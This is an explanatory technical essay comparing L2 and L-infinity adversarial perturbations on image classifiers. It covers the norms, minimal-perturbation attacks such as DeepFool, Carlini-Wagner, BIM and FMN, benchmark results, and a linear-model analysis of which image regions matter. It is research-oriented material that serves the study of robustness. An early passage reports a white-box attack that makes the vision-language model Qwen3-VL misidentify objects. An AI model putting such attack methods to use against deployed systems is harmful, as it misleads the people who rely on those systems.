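# L2 and L-infinity adversarial perturbations: how their structure differs and whether the same image regions matter to both

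## Two ways to measure a small change, and two questions about where it acts

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet recognised correctly and altered them so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

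The weakness persists more than a decade later. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, with full access to its internals. They changed no pixel value by more than 4/255, or 1.6% of the full range. In 38% of their image pairs, the model named the object the attackers had chosen, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was. The best-studied defence is adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples to resist them. It gives only partial protection. The most robust classifier in one track of Bunzel's (2026) survey, *VanillaBench*, gets 93.6% of unaltered test images right and 75.28% under attack.

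Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how it is measured, and most research uses either the L2 norm or the L-infinity norm. The smallest adversarial perturbation under L2 is strong in some places and faint in others, while the smallest under L-infinity has nearly the same strength everywhere. Despite this difference, the two attacks may well exploit the same parts of the image.

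### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a vector, or list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image of h by w pixels as hw numbers. A colour image has 3hw numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Every number lies between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

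The classifier computes one score per class from the image x, a list of pixel values, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that is added to the image, so the classifier receives x + δ instead of x. To change the answer, δ has to close the margin, which is the gap between the score of the current answer and the score of the class that will replace it.

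In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack can be built by running a targeted attack on each wrong class and keeping the smallest perturbation, which takes nine runs on CIFAR-10. The choice matters when comparing norms. Untargeted attacks under different norms might change the same photograph of a dog to "cat" and to "horse", and their perturbations could then differ because of the class rather than the norm.

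An attacker finds out which way to push from the gradient, the vector that gives, for each pixel value, how fast a score changes as that value changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a picture, the saliency map, which is bright where a tiny change would move the class score most. For small changes, the total effect on the score is roughly a sum of products, with g for the gradient:

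change in score ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If each of n values moves by ε in the direction that helps the attack, and the entries of the gradient have an average size of m, the score moves by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072 and illustrative values of ε = 0.01 and m = 0.05, the score moves by about 1.5, although each pixel value adds only 0.0005 on average. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its helpful and unhelpful changes cancel on average.

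A value with ten times the gradient of its neighbour contributes ten times as much to the sum for the same shift.

### The two norms

The L2 norm of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values, which is ordinary straight-line distance carried over to 3,072 dimensions. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

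‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

If the red value of one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image changes from 0.2 to 0.7, the L2 and L-infinity norms of the change are both 0.5. If all 3,072 values in the original image change by 0.01 instead, the L2 norm is slightly larger, at 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55, but the L-infinity norm is 0.01, fifty times smaller.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
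|---|---|---|
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every value by 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every value by 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.009 |

The usual limits in robustness tests on CIFAR-10, which Bunzel also uses, are 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 0.5 in the L2 norm. Neither limit is stricter than the other, because each allows perturbations that the other rules out. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, three and a half times the L2 limit, while changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 limit but is sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

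The L2 norm is at least the L-infinity norm and at most √n times it. The two are equal when only one value changes, and the L2 norm is √n times the L-infinity norm when every value changes by the same amount. This factor grows with image size, from about 55 for CIFAR-10 images to about 388 for images of 224 by 224 pixels. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses it to convert an L-infinity budget of 3/255 at that size into a worst-case L2 norm of roughly 5 (4.6 before rounding).

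Neither norm measures what a person notices. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance perfectly measures similarity to the human eye, and they don't choose a best one. Goodfellow and colleagues argue for the L-infinity norm because digital images often store brightness in steps of 1/255 and discard anything finer, so a classifier should not react when every value changes by less than one step. That argument is fair for changes that small, but it doesn't cover a budget of eight steps. The safest course is to make the norm and the radius part of the definition of an adversarial example, as the deep learning theory *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does.

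### The smallest change that works

The minimal perturbation is the perturbation of smallest norm that still changes the classifier's answer as required. For a targeted attack with target class t, it is the solution of a constrained minimisation:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to: the classifier's answer for x + δ is t, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Here p is 2 or ∞. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in this form for the L2 norm. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) posed the untargeted version, in which the predicted class for x + δ only has to differ from the one for x.

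Szegedy and colleagues noted that the smallest adversarial perturbation is hard to compute exactly in general, so they approximated it. Later algorithms also search for a perturbation that fools the model. As Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adversarial Frontiers*, the norm of the perturbation found is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and a better search may find a smaller perturbation.

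There may also be several minimal perturbations with exactly the same norm. Such ties arise easily under the L-infinity norm. If one value has to change by 0.01, an attacker can also change a value that has no effect on the score by up to 0.01 without changing the norm. When there are ties, the perturbations may be strong in different places, so a map of these places depends partly on the algorithm used to find the perturbation.

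Much of the literature instead uses fixed-budget attacks, which do as much damage as they can within a preset norm, such as 8/255, and do not look for the smallest norm. Scionis and colleagues object to testing at a single budget because the ranking of classifiers can change with the budget. On CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, they found that 17 defences moved by at least five places when they varied the budget. Fixed-budget attacks also complicate questions about where a perturbation acts, because they can keep changing the image after the classifier's answer has flipped, so the perturbation may include many unnecessary changes.

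### Where the change is large, and where the attack depends on it

A norm limits how much an image changes but does not fix how the change is distributed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much the distribution matters, using attacks that limit the sum of absolute changes (the L1 norm). Such attacks tend to concentrate their change on a few values, so the researchers also capped the change to each value at 32/255. Across 18 settings with ordinarily trained classifiers, the attacks kept a median 97% of their success rate, while the median size of the largest single change fell by 80%. Much of the concentration therefore came from the L1 limit and was not needed to fool the classifier. Results for adversarially trained classifiers were more mixed. Still, the experiment suggests that a large change in one part of an image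 does not necessarily mean the classifier is especially vulnerable there.

Two kinds of map address these questions separately. A magnitude map shows how strongly a perturbation changes each region of the image. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) divides each image into a grid of 8 by 8 regions and computes the square root of the sum of squared changes in each region. On a CIFAR-10 image, each region would contain 48 values. The single change of 0.5 from the table would give one region a magnitude of 0.5 and the other 63 a magnitude of zero. The change of 0.01 to every value would give all 64 regions a magnitude of 0.069.

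An importance map shows how much the attack depends on being able to change each region. To make one, researchers put some regions off limits, run the attack again, and measure the norm of the smallest successful perturbation the attack can find. If the norm rises sharply when a region is off limits, the attack depends on that region. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker who can't change a bird's head and neck has to make much larger changes elsewhere. Unlike a magnitude map, which describes one perturbation, an importance map describes many attacks, each with different pixels off limits.

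A portrait against a plain wall shows how the two maps can differ. Suppose the face and the wall each take up half the pixel values, every face value has nine times the gradient of a wall value, and the score changes in exact proportion to each shift. An L-infinity attack shifts every value by 0.01, which is just enough to close the margin. The magnitude map is therefore uniform, but the face accounts for 90% of the change in the score. If the attacker can't alter the wall, the shifts on the face have to grow only to about 0.011. If the attacker can't alter the face, the shifts on the wall have to grow to 0.1. The importance map would therefore show the face much more strongly than the wall.

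In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) ranked the locations in an image by the gradient of the correct class's score and measured how much of the total change standard attacks place in the top tenth. These attacks placed roughly 10.6 to 11.3% there, only slightly more than the 10% an even spread would give. Their own attack, which rewards change in the high-ranked locations, placed 19.2 to 30.4% there and had a success rate 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points higher within the same budget.

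This is good evidence that attacks can put most of their change where the classifier is not especially sensitive, but weaker evidence about importance in the sense used here. Part of the gain came from spreading the change unevenly, regardless of the ranking. The attacks also had fixed limits on the change to each value and on the total change. Finally, a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the unaltered image, whereas importance here depends on the size of a complete attack. A region with a steep gradient may be dispensable if changing other regions instead takes little extra perturbation.

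Wang and colleagues claimed in 2021 that L2 and L-infinity perturbations differ markedly in magnitude from region to region, but that largely the same regions matter to both attacks. They based this on a comparison of both kinds of map across three classifiers and four image collections, with each average taken over ten images.

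## Producing minimal perturbations that can be compared

The comparison by Wang and colleagues, like any such comparison, depends on how close each attack gets to the minimal perturbation. If the L2 attack ends close to the minimum and the L-infinity attack ends far above it, their maps will differ partly because one search was worse. Computing the exact minimum is infeasible for large networks, and Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found that approximate searches sometimes overestimate it badly.

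### DeepFool: repeated linear approximation

DeepFool treats a curved classifier as if it were linear, takes the step that would fool the linear version, and repeats. Each round goes as follows:

1. For every other class k, compute the gap between the score of the original answer and the score of k at the current image.
2. Compute w, the gradient of k's score minus the gradient of the original class's score. It shows which changes help k to catch up.
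3. Estimate the distance to each class from its gap and its w, and pick the nearest class.
4. Move just far enough to close that gap if the classifier were linear.

The norm matters only in the last two steps:

L2: distance = gap / ‖w‖₂, step = (gap / ‖w‖₂²) × w

L-infinity: distance = gap / ‖w‖₁, step = (gap / ‖w‖₁) × sign(w)

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w, and sign(w) replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. The L2 step changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient, while the L-infinity step changes every value with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. For a targeted attack, the attacker fixes the class k in advance.

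The rounds end when the classifier's answer changes. Since the perturbed image often lands exactly on the boundary between two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to move the image across. They also say that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool often fails to find the minimal L2 perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, tested its output against two properties of a minimal perturbation. A minimal perturbation ends on the decision boundary, so shrinking it even slightly should restore the original classification. It also meets the boundary at a right angle, so it should be parallel to the gradient at its end point. On CIFAR-10, many DeepFool perturbations still changed the classification after being shrunk by several per cent. The cosine of the angle between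 the perturbation and the gradient, which should be 1, was 0.89 for a small network and 0.14 for the larger ResNet-18.

SuperDeepFool addresses this by adding a step after DeepFool reaches a new class. It computes the gradient there, keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along that gradient, and starts again from the resulting point. The cosine for ResNet-18 rose to 0.72. On another ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the median L2 norm fell from 0.26 to 0.09, but it took 25 gradient computations per image instead of 14. A magnitude map made with plain DeepFool may therefore show a perturbation almost three times as large as necessary, much of it in directions that do little to change the class.

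The right-angle test applies only to L2. Under L-infinity, every pixel value with a non-zero gradient at the end point should have moved by the full amount in the direction that helps the attack, unless it reached black or white first.

### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty for L2

The requirement that the classifier's answer be t is all or nothing, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty:

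minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × max(highest other score − score of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the penalty is proportional to the remaining margin and vanishes once t takes the lead. With a positive κ, t must lead by at least κ. The constant c sets the weight of the margin relative to the norm. If c is too small, the attack fails. If it is too large, the optimiser moves quickly to the target class but does little to reduce the norm. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. In a test on handwritten digits, the resulting norm was within 5% of the norm from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

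To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write each value as (tanh(v) + 1)/2, which can't leave that range, and optimise v instead. They also start from several random points near the image, because a single descent can get stuck. The attack takes a lot of computation. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted 90,000 gradient computations per image, and the resulting perturbations had a median norm of 0.12.

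The L-infinity norm works poorly in the same formula because it depends only on the largest change. If one value has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the optimiser reduces the first while the second can grow, then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by penalising every change above a threshold and lowering the threshold by 10% each time all the changes were below it.

### BIM: a search over budgets for L-infinity

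The usual choice for L-infinity is simpler. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats one small step. In its targeted form the step is:

next image = clip(current image − α × sign(gradient of the loss for t))

The loss falls as the classifier gives t a higher probability. Clipping keeps every value within ε of the original and inside the pixel range. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1/255, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten for a budget of 8/255.

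BIM is a fixed-budget attack, but searching over the budget ε makes it approximately minimal. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, start at 1/255, double the budget after a failure and halve it after a success. Once they have one budget that fails and one that works, they repeatedly test the midpoint. Suppose BIM needs 3.3/255 for some image. It fails at 1/255 and 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255, and seven more runs narrow the gap between the failing and successful budgets from 2/255 to about 0.016/255. At the smallest successful budget, the attack can make almost no unnecessary changes.

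The step size has to shrink along with the budget. When Carlini and Wagner ran such a search, they held the step size α at 1/256. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smallest untargeted perturbations they found this way had an average norm of 0.004, which is a single step. A search with steps that large can hardly find anything smaller. Also, if the search fails at some budget, a perturbation of that size may still exist.

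Even so, this search can find smaller perturbations than more elaborate methods. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target class for each image, its perturbations had an average L-infinity norm of 0.0078, against 0.0092 for Carlini and Wagner's own attack. With the hardest target class, its average was larger, at 0.023 against 0.019.

### Newer attacks and a benchmark

If the two norms are attacked with different algorithms, a difference between the maps could come from the algorithms rather than the norms. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) presents the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which covers both norms and accepts a target class. FMN shrinks the perturbation budget ε by a small fraction after a success and enlarges it after a failure. Between these adjustments, it moves the image along the gradient and pulls the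 perturbation back within ε. The adjustments get smaller over time, so the image settles near the decision boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024) adds a search for the attack's best settings.

FMN and BIM can produce different L-infinity perturbation maps even when they reach the same norm. BIM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes barely relevant pixel values by the same amount at each step as decisive ones. FMN changes each value in proportion to its gradient and clips any change larger than ε, which can leave the barely relevant values almost untouched. If L-infinity perturbations look flat, it is therefore worth checking whether the flatness comes only from BIM's sign step.

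Like DeepFool, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein approximates the boundary as linear, but it takes the pixel range into account when computing the step, whereas DeepFool computes the step first and clips afterwards. Each step moves to a blend of two points on the approximate boundary, the one nearest the current image and the one nearest the original, which keeps the search from drifting away from the original. After each success, FAB moves a tenth of the way back toward the original and tries again. As Pintor and colleagues note, FAB doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong class the model predicts, which makes matched comparisons harder.

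Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, giving each at most 2,000 passes through the classifier per image. Their score is 100% for an attack that always matches the smallest perturbation found by any of the attacks. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | L2 score | L-infinity score |
|---|---|---|
| APGD (fixed-budget, with a search over ε) | 92.9% | 97.5% |
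| DDN (L2-only forerunner of FMN) | 92.9% | – |
| FMN | 90.8% | not in the top five |
| BIM (with a search over ε) | not in the top five | 94.6% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox library) | 40.6% | 46.8% |

BIM with a budget search is thus a reasonable choice for L-infinity, and DeepFool is a poor one for either norm. Carlini–Wagner under L2 is less predictable, as its Foolbox version scored from 58.3% to 95.8% across five classifiers, with a budget far smaller than the attack normally uses. The benchmark did not include SuperDeepFool, and all its attacks were untargeted.

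Two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. On ImageNet under L-infinity, one implementation of APGD scored 97% and another 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two used different loss functions. Reporting only "we used APGD" therefore omits implementation details, such as the loss function, that can matter more than the choice of attack.

### What has to be equal

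A researcher can attribute a difference between two perturbations to the norm only if both were produced with the same classifier, image, target class, required lead over the other classes, treatment of the pixel range and optimisation effort.

The L2 and L-infinity perturbations need to come from the same trained classifier, because the size of a minimal perturbation depends on training as well as architecture. With SuperDeepFool, the median L2 norm on ImageNet was 0.09 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and 0.80 for an adversarially trained one.

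Even when two attacks start from the same images, their average perturbation sizes may cover different images, because averages often include only successful attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 test with random target classes, the single-step fast gradient sign method's perturbations had an average norm of 0.029, but the method succeeded on only 51% of images. That average excludes the other 49%, which were probably harder. The comparison should include only images on which both attacks succeed.

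If the target class is left open, the L2 and L-infinity attacks can reach different classes, which can spoil the comparison even when both attacks work perfectly. Suppose an image has two pixel values, and its score is 1 above the scores of two wrong classes, "cat" and "horse". Let w, the gradient of the score gap, be (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.6) for "horse". By DeepFool's formulas, "cat" is nearer in L2 (1 versus 1.18), but "horse" is nearer in L-infinity (0.83 versus 1). L-infinity favours classes that can be reached by small changes to many pixels. The choice of class also affects the size of the perturbation considerably. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average norm of 0.17 for the easiest class and 0.51 for the hardest.

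By default, attacks differ in how large a lead they require for the target class. Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0 stops at the decision boundary, DeepFool adds 2% to the perturbation to cross it, and BIM keeps increasing the target's probability for as long as it runs. Shrinking each finished perturbation until the target class barely wins makes the leads equal but doesn't change the perturbation's shape. An attack that required a large lead may have changed regions that didn't need to change for a smaller one, so it is better to set the same lead for every attack from the start.

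Clipping matters most in very bright and very dark areas. A white pixel value can't increase, so if the classifier is sensitive only to an increase there, a valid attack has to leave it unchanged. An attack that ignores the pixel range would change it strongly. Rounding to whole brightness steps can also erase nearly all of a small L2 perturbation. For example, an L2 norm of 0.09 over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image works out to a typical change of 0.06 of one step. Carlini and Wagner repair rounded images by adjusting one pixel value at a time, but that changes the perturbation's shape. For maps, it seems safer to leave both perturbations unrounded.

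The number of steps is a bad measure of computation, since some attacks compute several gradients per step. Pintor and colleagues gave each attack at least 1,000 forward passes and tuned its settings, in one version separately for every image. Even equal computation doesn't guarantee equal convergence. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that cutting one attack, ALMA, from 1,000 steps to 100 raised the median norm of its perturbations fourfold on a robust classifier of handwritten digits. It is more reliable to run several attacks under each norm, keep the smallest successful perturbation, and increase the computation until that perturbation stops shrinking.

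### A test of minimality

Masking, which means forbidding changes to some pixels, gives a simple check on whether an attack has converged. Every perturbation that respects the mask is also open to an attacker without one. The true minimum with a mask therefore can't be lower than the true minimum without it:

minimum norm with all pixels allowed ≤ minimum norm with some pixels forbidden

If a masked attack finds a smaller norm than the unmasked attack on the same image, with the same target and lead, the unmasked attack had not converged. The masked result is a better solution to the unmasked problem, and the researcher can restart the unmasked attack from it. An unmasked attack that passes this test may still be far from the minimum if the masked attacks are equally bad. The test doesn't require knowing the true minimum, and researchers who already run masked attacks to measure importance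 can apply it without running any more attacks.

Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) reported exactly the result that should be impossible for minimal perturbations, as their title makes plain: *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*. They attacked three ImageNet classifiers with BIM-like sign steps of 0.004, for 250 steps, with no limit on the norm. They either let the attack change the whole image or confined it to a central square, an outer frame or randomly chosen pixels. An attack counted as successful if the image also fooled a second classifier. For images made on ResNet-50 and tested on AlexNet, the average L2 norms were:

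| Pixels the attack could change | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 6.79 |
| Central square, 150 pixels wide | 6.64 |
| Central square, 120 pixels wide | 4.50 |
| Central square, 90 pixels wide | 3.54 |
| Frame, 20 pixels wide | 4.77 |
| Random 17% of pixels | 4.59 |

If the perturbations were minimal, the norm would rise as the square shrinks, but here it falls by almost half. Even the frame and the random pixels give smaller norms than the whole image, so the smaller norms can't be due to the masks having found the regions that matter. Part of the drop may come from selection, because the averages for masked attacks leave out the images that no longer fooled the second classifier, about a quarter overall. But selection can't explain the image-by-image comparisons. The masked attack had the lower L-infinity norm in 43% of them, and in each of those cases the unmasked attack must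 have missed the minimum. Requiring the image to fool a second classifier doesn't change this, because a mask can't lower the minimum norm under any definition of success that stays the same with and without the mask.

Much of the L2 result comes from the sign step. Without a mask, a single step changes all 150,528 values by 0.004, which gives an L2 norm of about 1.55. Carlini and Wagner's finished attacks on another ImageNet classifier had an average L2 norm of 0.96 for random target classes. A step confined to the smallest square has a norm of only about 0.62. The mask lowers the norm by keeping the attack from changing pixels that hardly matter, but a proper L2 attack would avoid those changes without a mask.

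A valid certificate proves robustness to every perturbation within a given norm, including regional ones, so regional attacks cannot undermine certified defences, although Ozbulak and colleagues feared they could undermine any such guarantee, "certified or not". Their concern is fair for defences that researchers have tested only with attacks, since the results show how much larger than necessary the perturbations from a common kind of attack can be.

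Their comparison of regions with equal numbers of pixels is more reliable, because the sign step then has the same L2 norm in each. In all six pairings of classifiers, attacks on the smallest central square needed a lower average L2 norm than attacks on the narrowest frame. That suggests the centre of a photograph matters more to these attacks than its edge, though measuring how much more would require attacks that pass the masking test.

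## What a linear classifier predicts about shape and importance

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact minimal perturbation under either norm, whichever pixels the attacker is not allowed to change. The linear case therefore shows how the choice of norm affects magnitude maps and importance maps, without the errors of an imperfect search. These results are derived mathematically, and real networks follow them only approximately.

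### The two smallest perturbations

Suppose the attacker has picked a target class. Let m be the margin, and let w be a list of weights, one per pixel value. Each weight is the amount by which the target's score gains on the original class's score when that value rises by one unit. In a linear classifier the weights are the same for every image, and the perturbation closes the margin when

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ ≥ m

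The limits at black and white complicate matters and can wait.

Under the L-infinity norm, no value may change by more than some amount ε. Changing one value can therefore add at most ε times the absolute size of its weight to the sum, and changing all of them can add at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adding m to the sum thus requires an ε of at least m/‖w‖₁. The attacker achieves this minimum by changing every value by m/‖w‖₁ in the direction that helps. Changing one value by less would not make the perturbation smaller, because the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change.

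Under the L2 norm, holding back does save something. Each further bit of change to a value adds to the squared norm in proportion to how far that value has already moved, and it adds to the score in proportion to the weight. If one value had moved further for its weight than another, the attacker could shift some of the change to the other and end with a smaller norm. At the minimum, every change is therefore the same multiple of its weight. The results match the DeepFool steps, which for a linear classifier reach the boundary in a single round:

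L2: δ = (m / ‖w‖₂²) × w, with norm m / ‖w‖₂

L-infinity: δ = (m / ‖w‖₁) × sign(w), with norm m / ‖w‖₁

*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) lists the L2 and L-infinity solutions beside the solution for the L1 norm, which changes only the value with the largest absolute weight. A general formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues connects the L2 and L-infinity cases. Under an Lp norm, the size of each change is proportional to the absolute weight raised to the power 1/(p − 1). This is the absolute weight itself for p = 2 and its square root for p = 3. As p grows toward infinity, the changes become closer to equal in size across pixels.

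Suppose four pixel values have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the margin is 8, in arbitrary units. The absolute weights sum to 8 and the squared weights to 22.

| | Weight 4 | Weight 2 | Weight 1 | Weight 1 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 change | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.71 |
| L-infinity change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L2 perturbation is a scaled copy of the weights. The L-infinity perturbation has the same magnitude everywhere for any non-zero weights, so its magnitude map doesn't show where the classifier is sensitive. Even so, changing the value with weight 4 closes half the margin under L-infinity and 73% of it under L2.

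### The angle between them

The cosine of the angle between two perturbations measures how closely their directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. For the two minimal perturbations it is

cosine = ‖w‖₁ / (‖w‖₂ × √n)

For the four weights above, that gives 8 / (4.69 × 2) = 0.85. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) derives the same expression for a gradient and its signs. The expression equals 1 when all the weights have the same size, and it approaches 1/√n, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image, when one weight is much larger than the rest. If the L-infinity attack leaves input values with zero weight unchanged, n should count only the other values.

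Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, gave the cosine a more intuitive reading. In quantum mechanics, the participation ratio measures how many places an electron is effectively spread over. Their version for gradients is

participation ratio = (‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂)²

The participation ratio runs from 1, when one pixel value has all the weight, to n, when all have equal weight. The cosine is the square root of the participation ratio divided by n. In the small example the ratio is 64/22, or about 2.9, so the weight is effectively spread over 2.9 of the four values.

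For a large image, the cosine between the two minimal perturbations depends on the shape of the weights' distribution. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution around zero, the cosine is √(2/π), or about 0.80. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values, gives 1/√2, or about 0.71. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The minimal perturbations therefore point in broadly similar directions, even though the L2 perturbation changes some pixel values more than others and the L-infinity perturbation changes them all by the same amount.

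However, we cannot infer from this agreement where the large weights are. If the weights were shuffled among the pixels, the L2 perturbation would be large in different places, but its cosine with the new L-infinity perturbation would be the same, because the cosine depends only on the weights' magnitudes. A cosine of 0.80 is compatible with large weights clustered on a face or scattered across the image.

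The cosine also determines how well the flat L-infinity perturbation works as an L2 attack. Its L2 norm is the minimum divided by the cosine, which is 25% above the minimum for Gaussian weights and 41% above it for Laplace weights, so it is still a tolerable attack. The L2 perturbation is a poor L-infinity attack, because with 3,072 Gaussian weights its largest single change is about three times the L-infinity minimum.

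For a linear classifier under an L-infinity limit, the sign perturbation raises the target's score more than any other perturbation the limit allows, so its angle to the gradient is not a flaw. Cheng and colleagues treat the angle as one because attacks that use only the gradient's signs depart from the direction of steepest increase. Their experiments are consistent with the linear case. When they replaced the signs in BIM with the scaled gradient, both versions fooled Inception v3, the network that supplied the gradients, on every image. On a different network, Inception v4, the change raised the success rate of the same images from 29.4% to 41.9%.

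The cosine between the L2 and L-infinity directions can change considerably during training. Mehouachi and Jabari tracked the participation ratio in a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks. Such training sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks but still resists single-step ones. When this overfitting began, the participation ratio dropped sharply, so the angle between the two directions widened. With a budget of 8/255, ordinary single-step training left the network with 84.89% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under a strong combination of attacks.

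They then made the training norm depend on the gradient, moving it toward L2 whenever a few values dominated the gradient. Accuracy under the same attacks rose to 42.43%. That supports their hypothesis that concentrated gradients and L-infinity steps together cause the collapse, although a drop that coincides with the collapse could also be a symptom of it. How different the L2 and L-infinity perturbations look depends on the classifier and its training as well as on the image.

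### The cost of losing one value

When some pixels are off limits, the attacker simply applies the same formulas to the weights that remain. If the value with weight 4 can't change, the absolute weights add up to 4 instead of 8 and the L-infinity cost doubles to 2. The squared weights add up to 6 instead of 22, and the L2 cost goes from 1.71 to 3.27. Doing this for each value in turn gives:

| Value off limits | Rise in L2 cost | Rise in L-infinity cost |
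|---|---|---|
| Weight 4 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Weight 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Weight 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Weight 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The two perturbations have very different shapes but produce the same order of importance for any set of weights, because a weight with a larger absolute value also has a larger square.

Both norms rank the input values in the same order, but importance is more concentrated on the strongest values under L2 because squaring widens the gaps between weights. The value with weight 4 accounts for 86% of the total rise under L2 and 62% under L-infinity. In the earlier portrait against a plain wall, the face accounted for 90% of the change in score under L-infinity and would account for 99% under L2.

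### When regions change places

Importance maps usually cover regions of many values, and there the two norms can disagree about the order. Let Q be the sum of squared weights in a region and A the sum of its absolute weights. With that region off limits, the costs become:

L2 cost = m / √(‖w‖₂² − Q)

L-infinity cost = m / (‖w‖₁ − A)

A region's importance increases with the sum of its squared weights (Q) under L2 and with the sum of its absolute weights (A) under L-infinity.

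Suppose an image has only two regions, one with weights 3, 0, 0 and 0 and the other with weights 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the margin is 12 and every pixel can change, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has size 3.33 under L2 and 1.71 under L-infinity.

| Region off limits | Q | A | L2 cost | L-infinity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

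The L2 attack depends more on the region with one strong weight, while the L-infinity attack depends more on the region with four weak ones. L-infinity limits only the largest change to any pixel, so an attacker can change all four weakly weighted pixels without having to change other pixels less. Under L2, every change adds to the total size of the perturbation, which leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

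The participation ratio shows how far apart two regions have to be for such a swap. Computed within a region, it equals A²/Q, so regions with the same participation ratio always keep their order. The order reverses only if the region with the larger absolute sum also spreads its weights more evenly, and by enough:

(larger A / smaller A)² < (its participation ratio / the other region's participation ratio)

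In the example, the left side is (4/3)², or 1.8, and the right side is 4, so the regions swap.

In an 8-by-8 grid on a CIFAR-10 image, a region's 48 values would have a participation ratio of about 31 with Gaussian weights and 24 with Laplace weights. By the inequality, the two importance maps can rank a Gaussian region and a Laplace region in opposite orders only if the regions' absolute sums differ by less than about 13%. The linear model therefore predicts that the maps rank regions in mostly the same order, with swaps between regions that are nearly tied. Larger disagreements should involve a region with one small, decisive detail and a region with broad but weak influence. A single colour pixel also counts as a region, because excluding it from the perturbation removes its red, green and blue values together.

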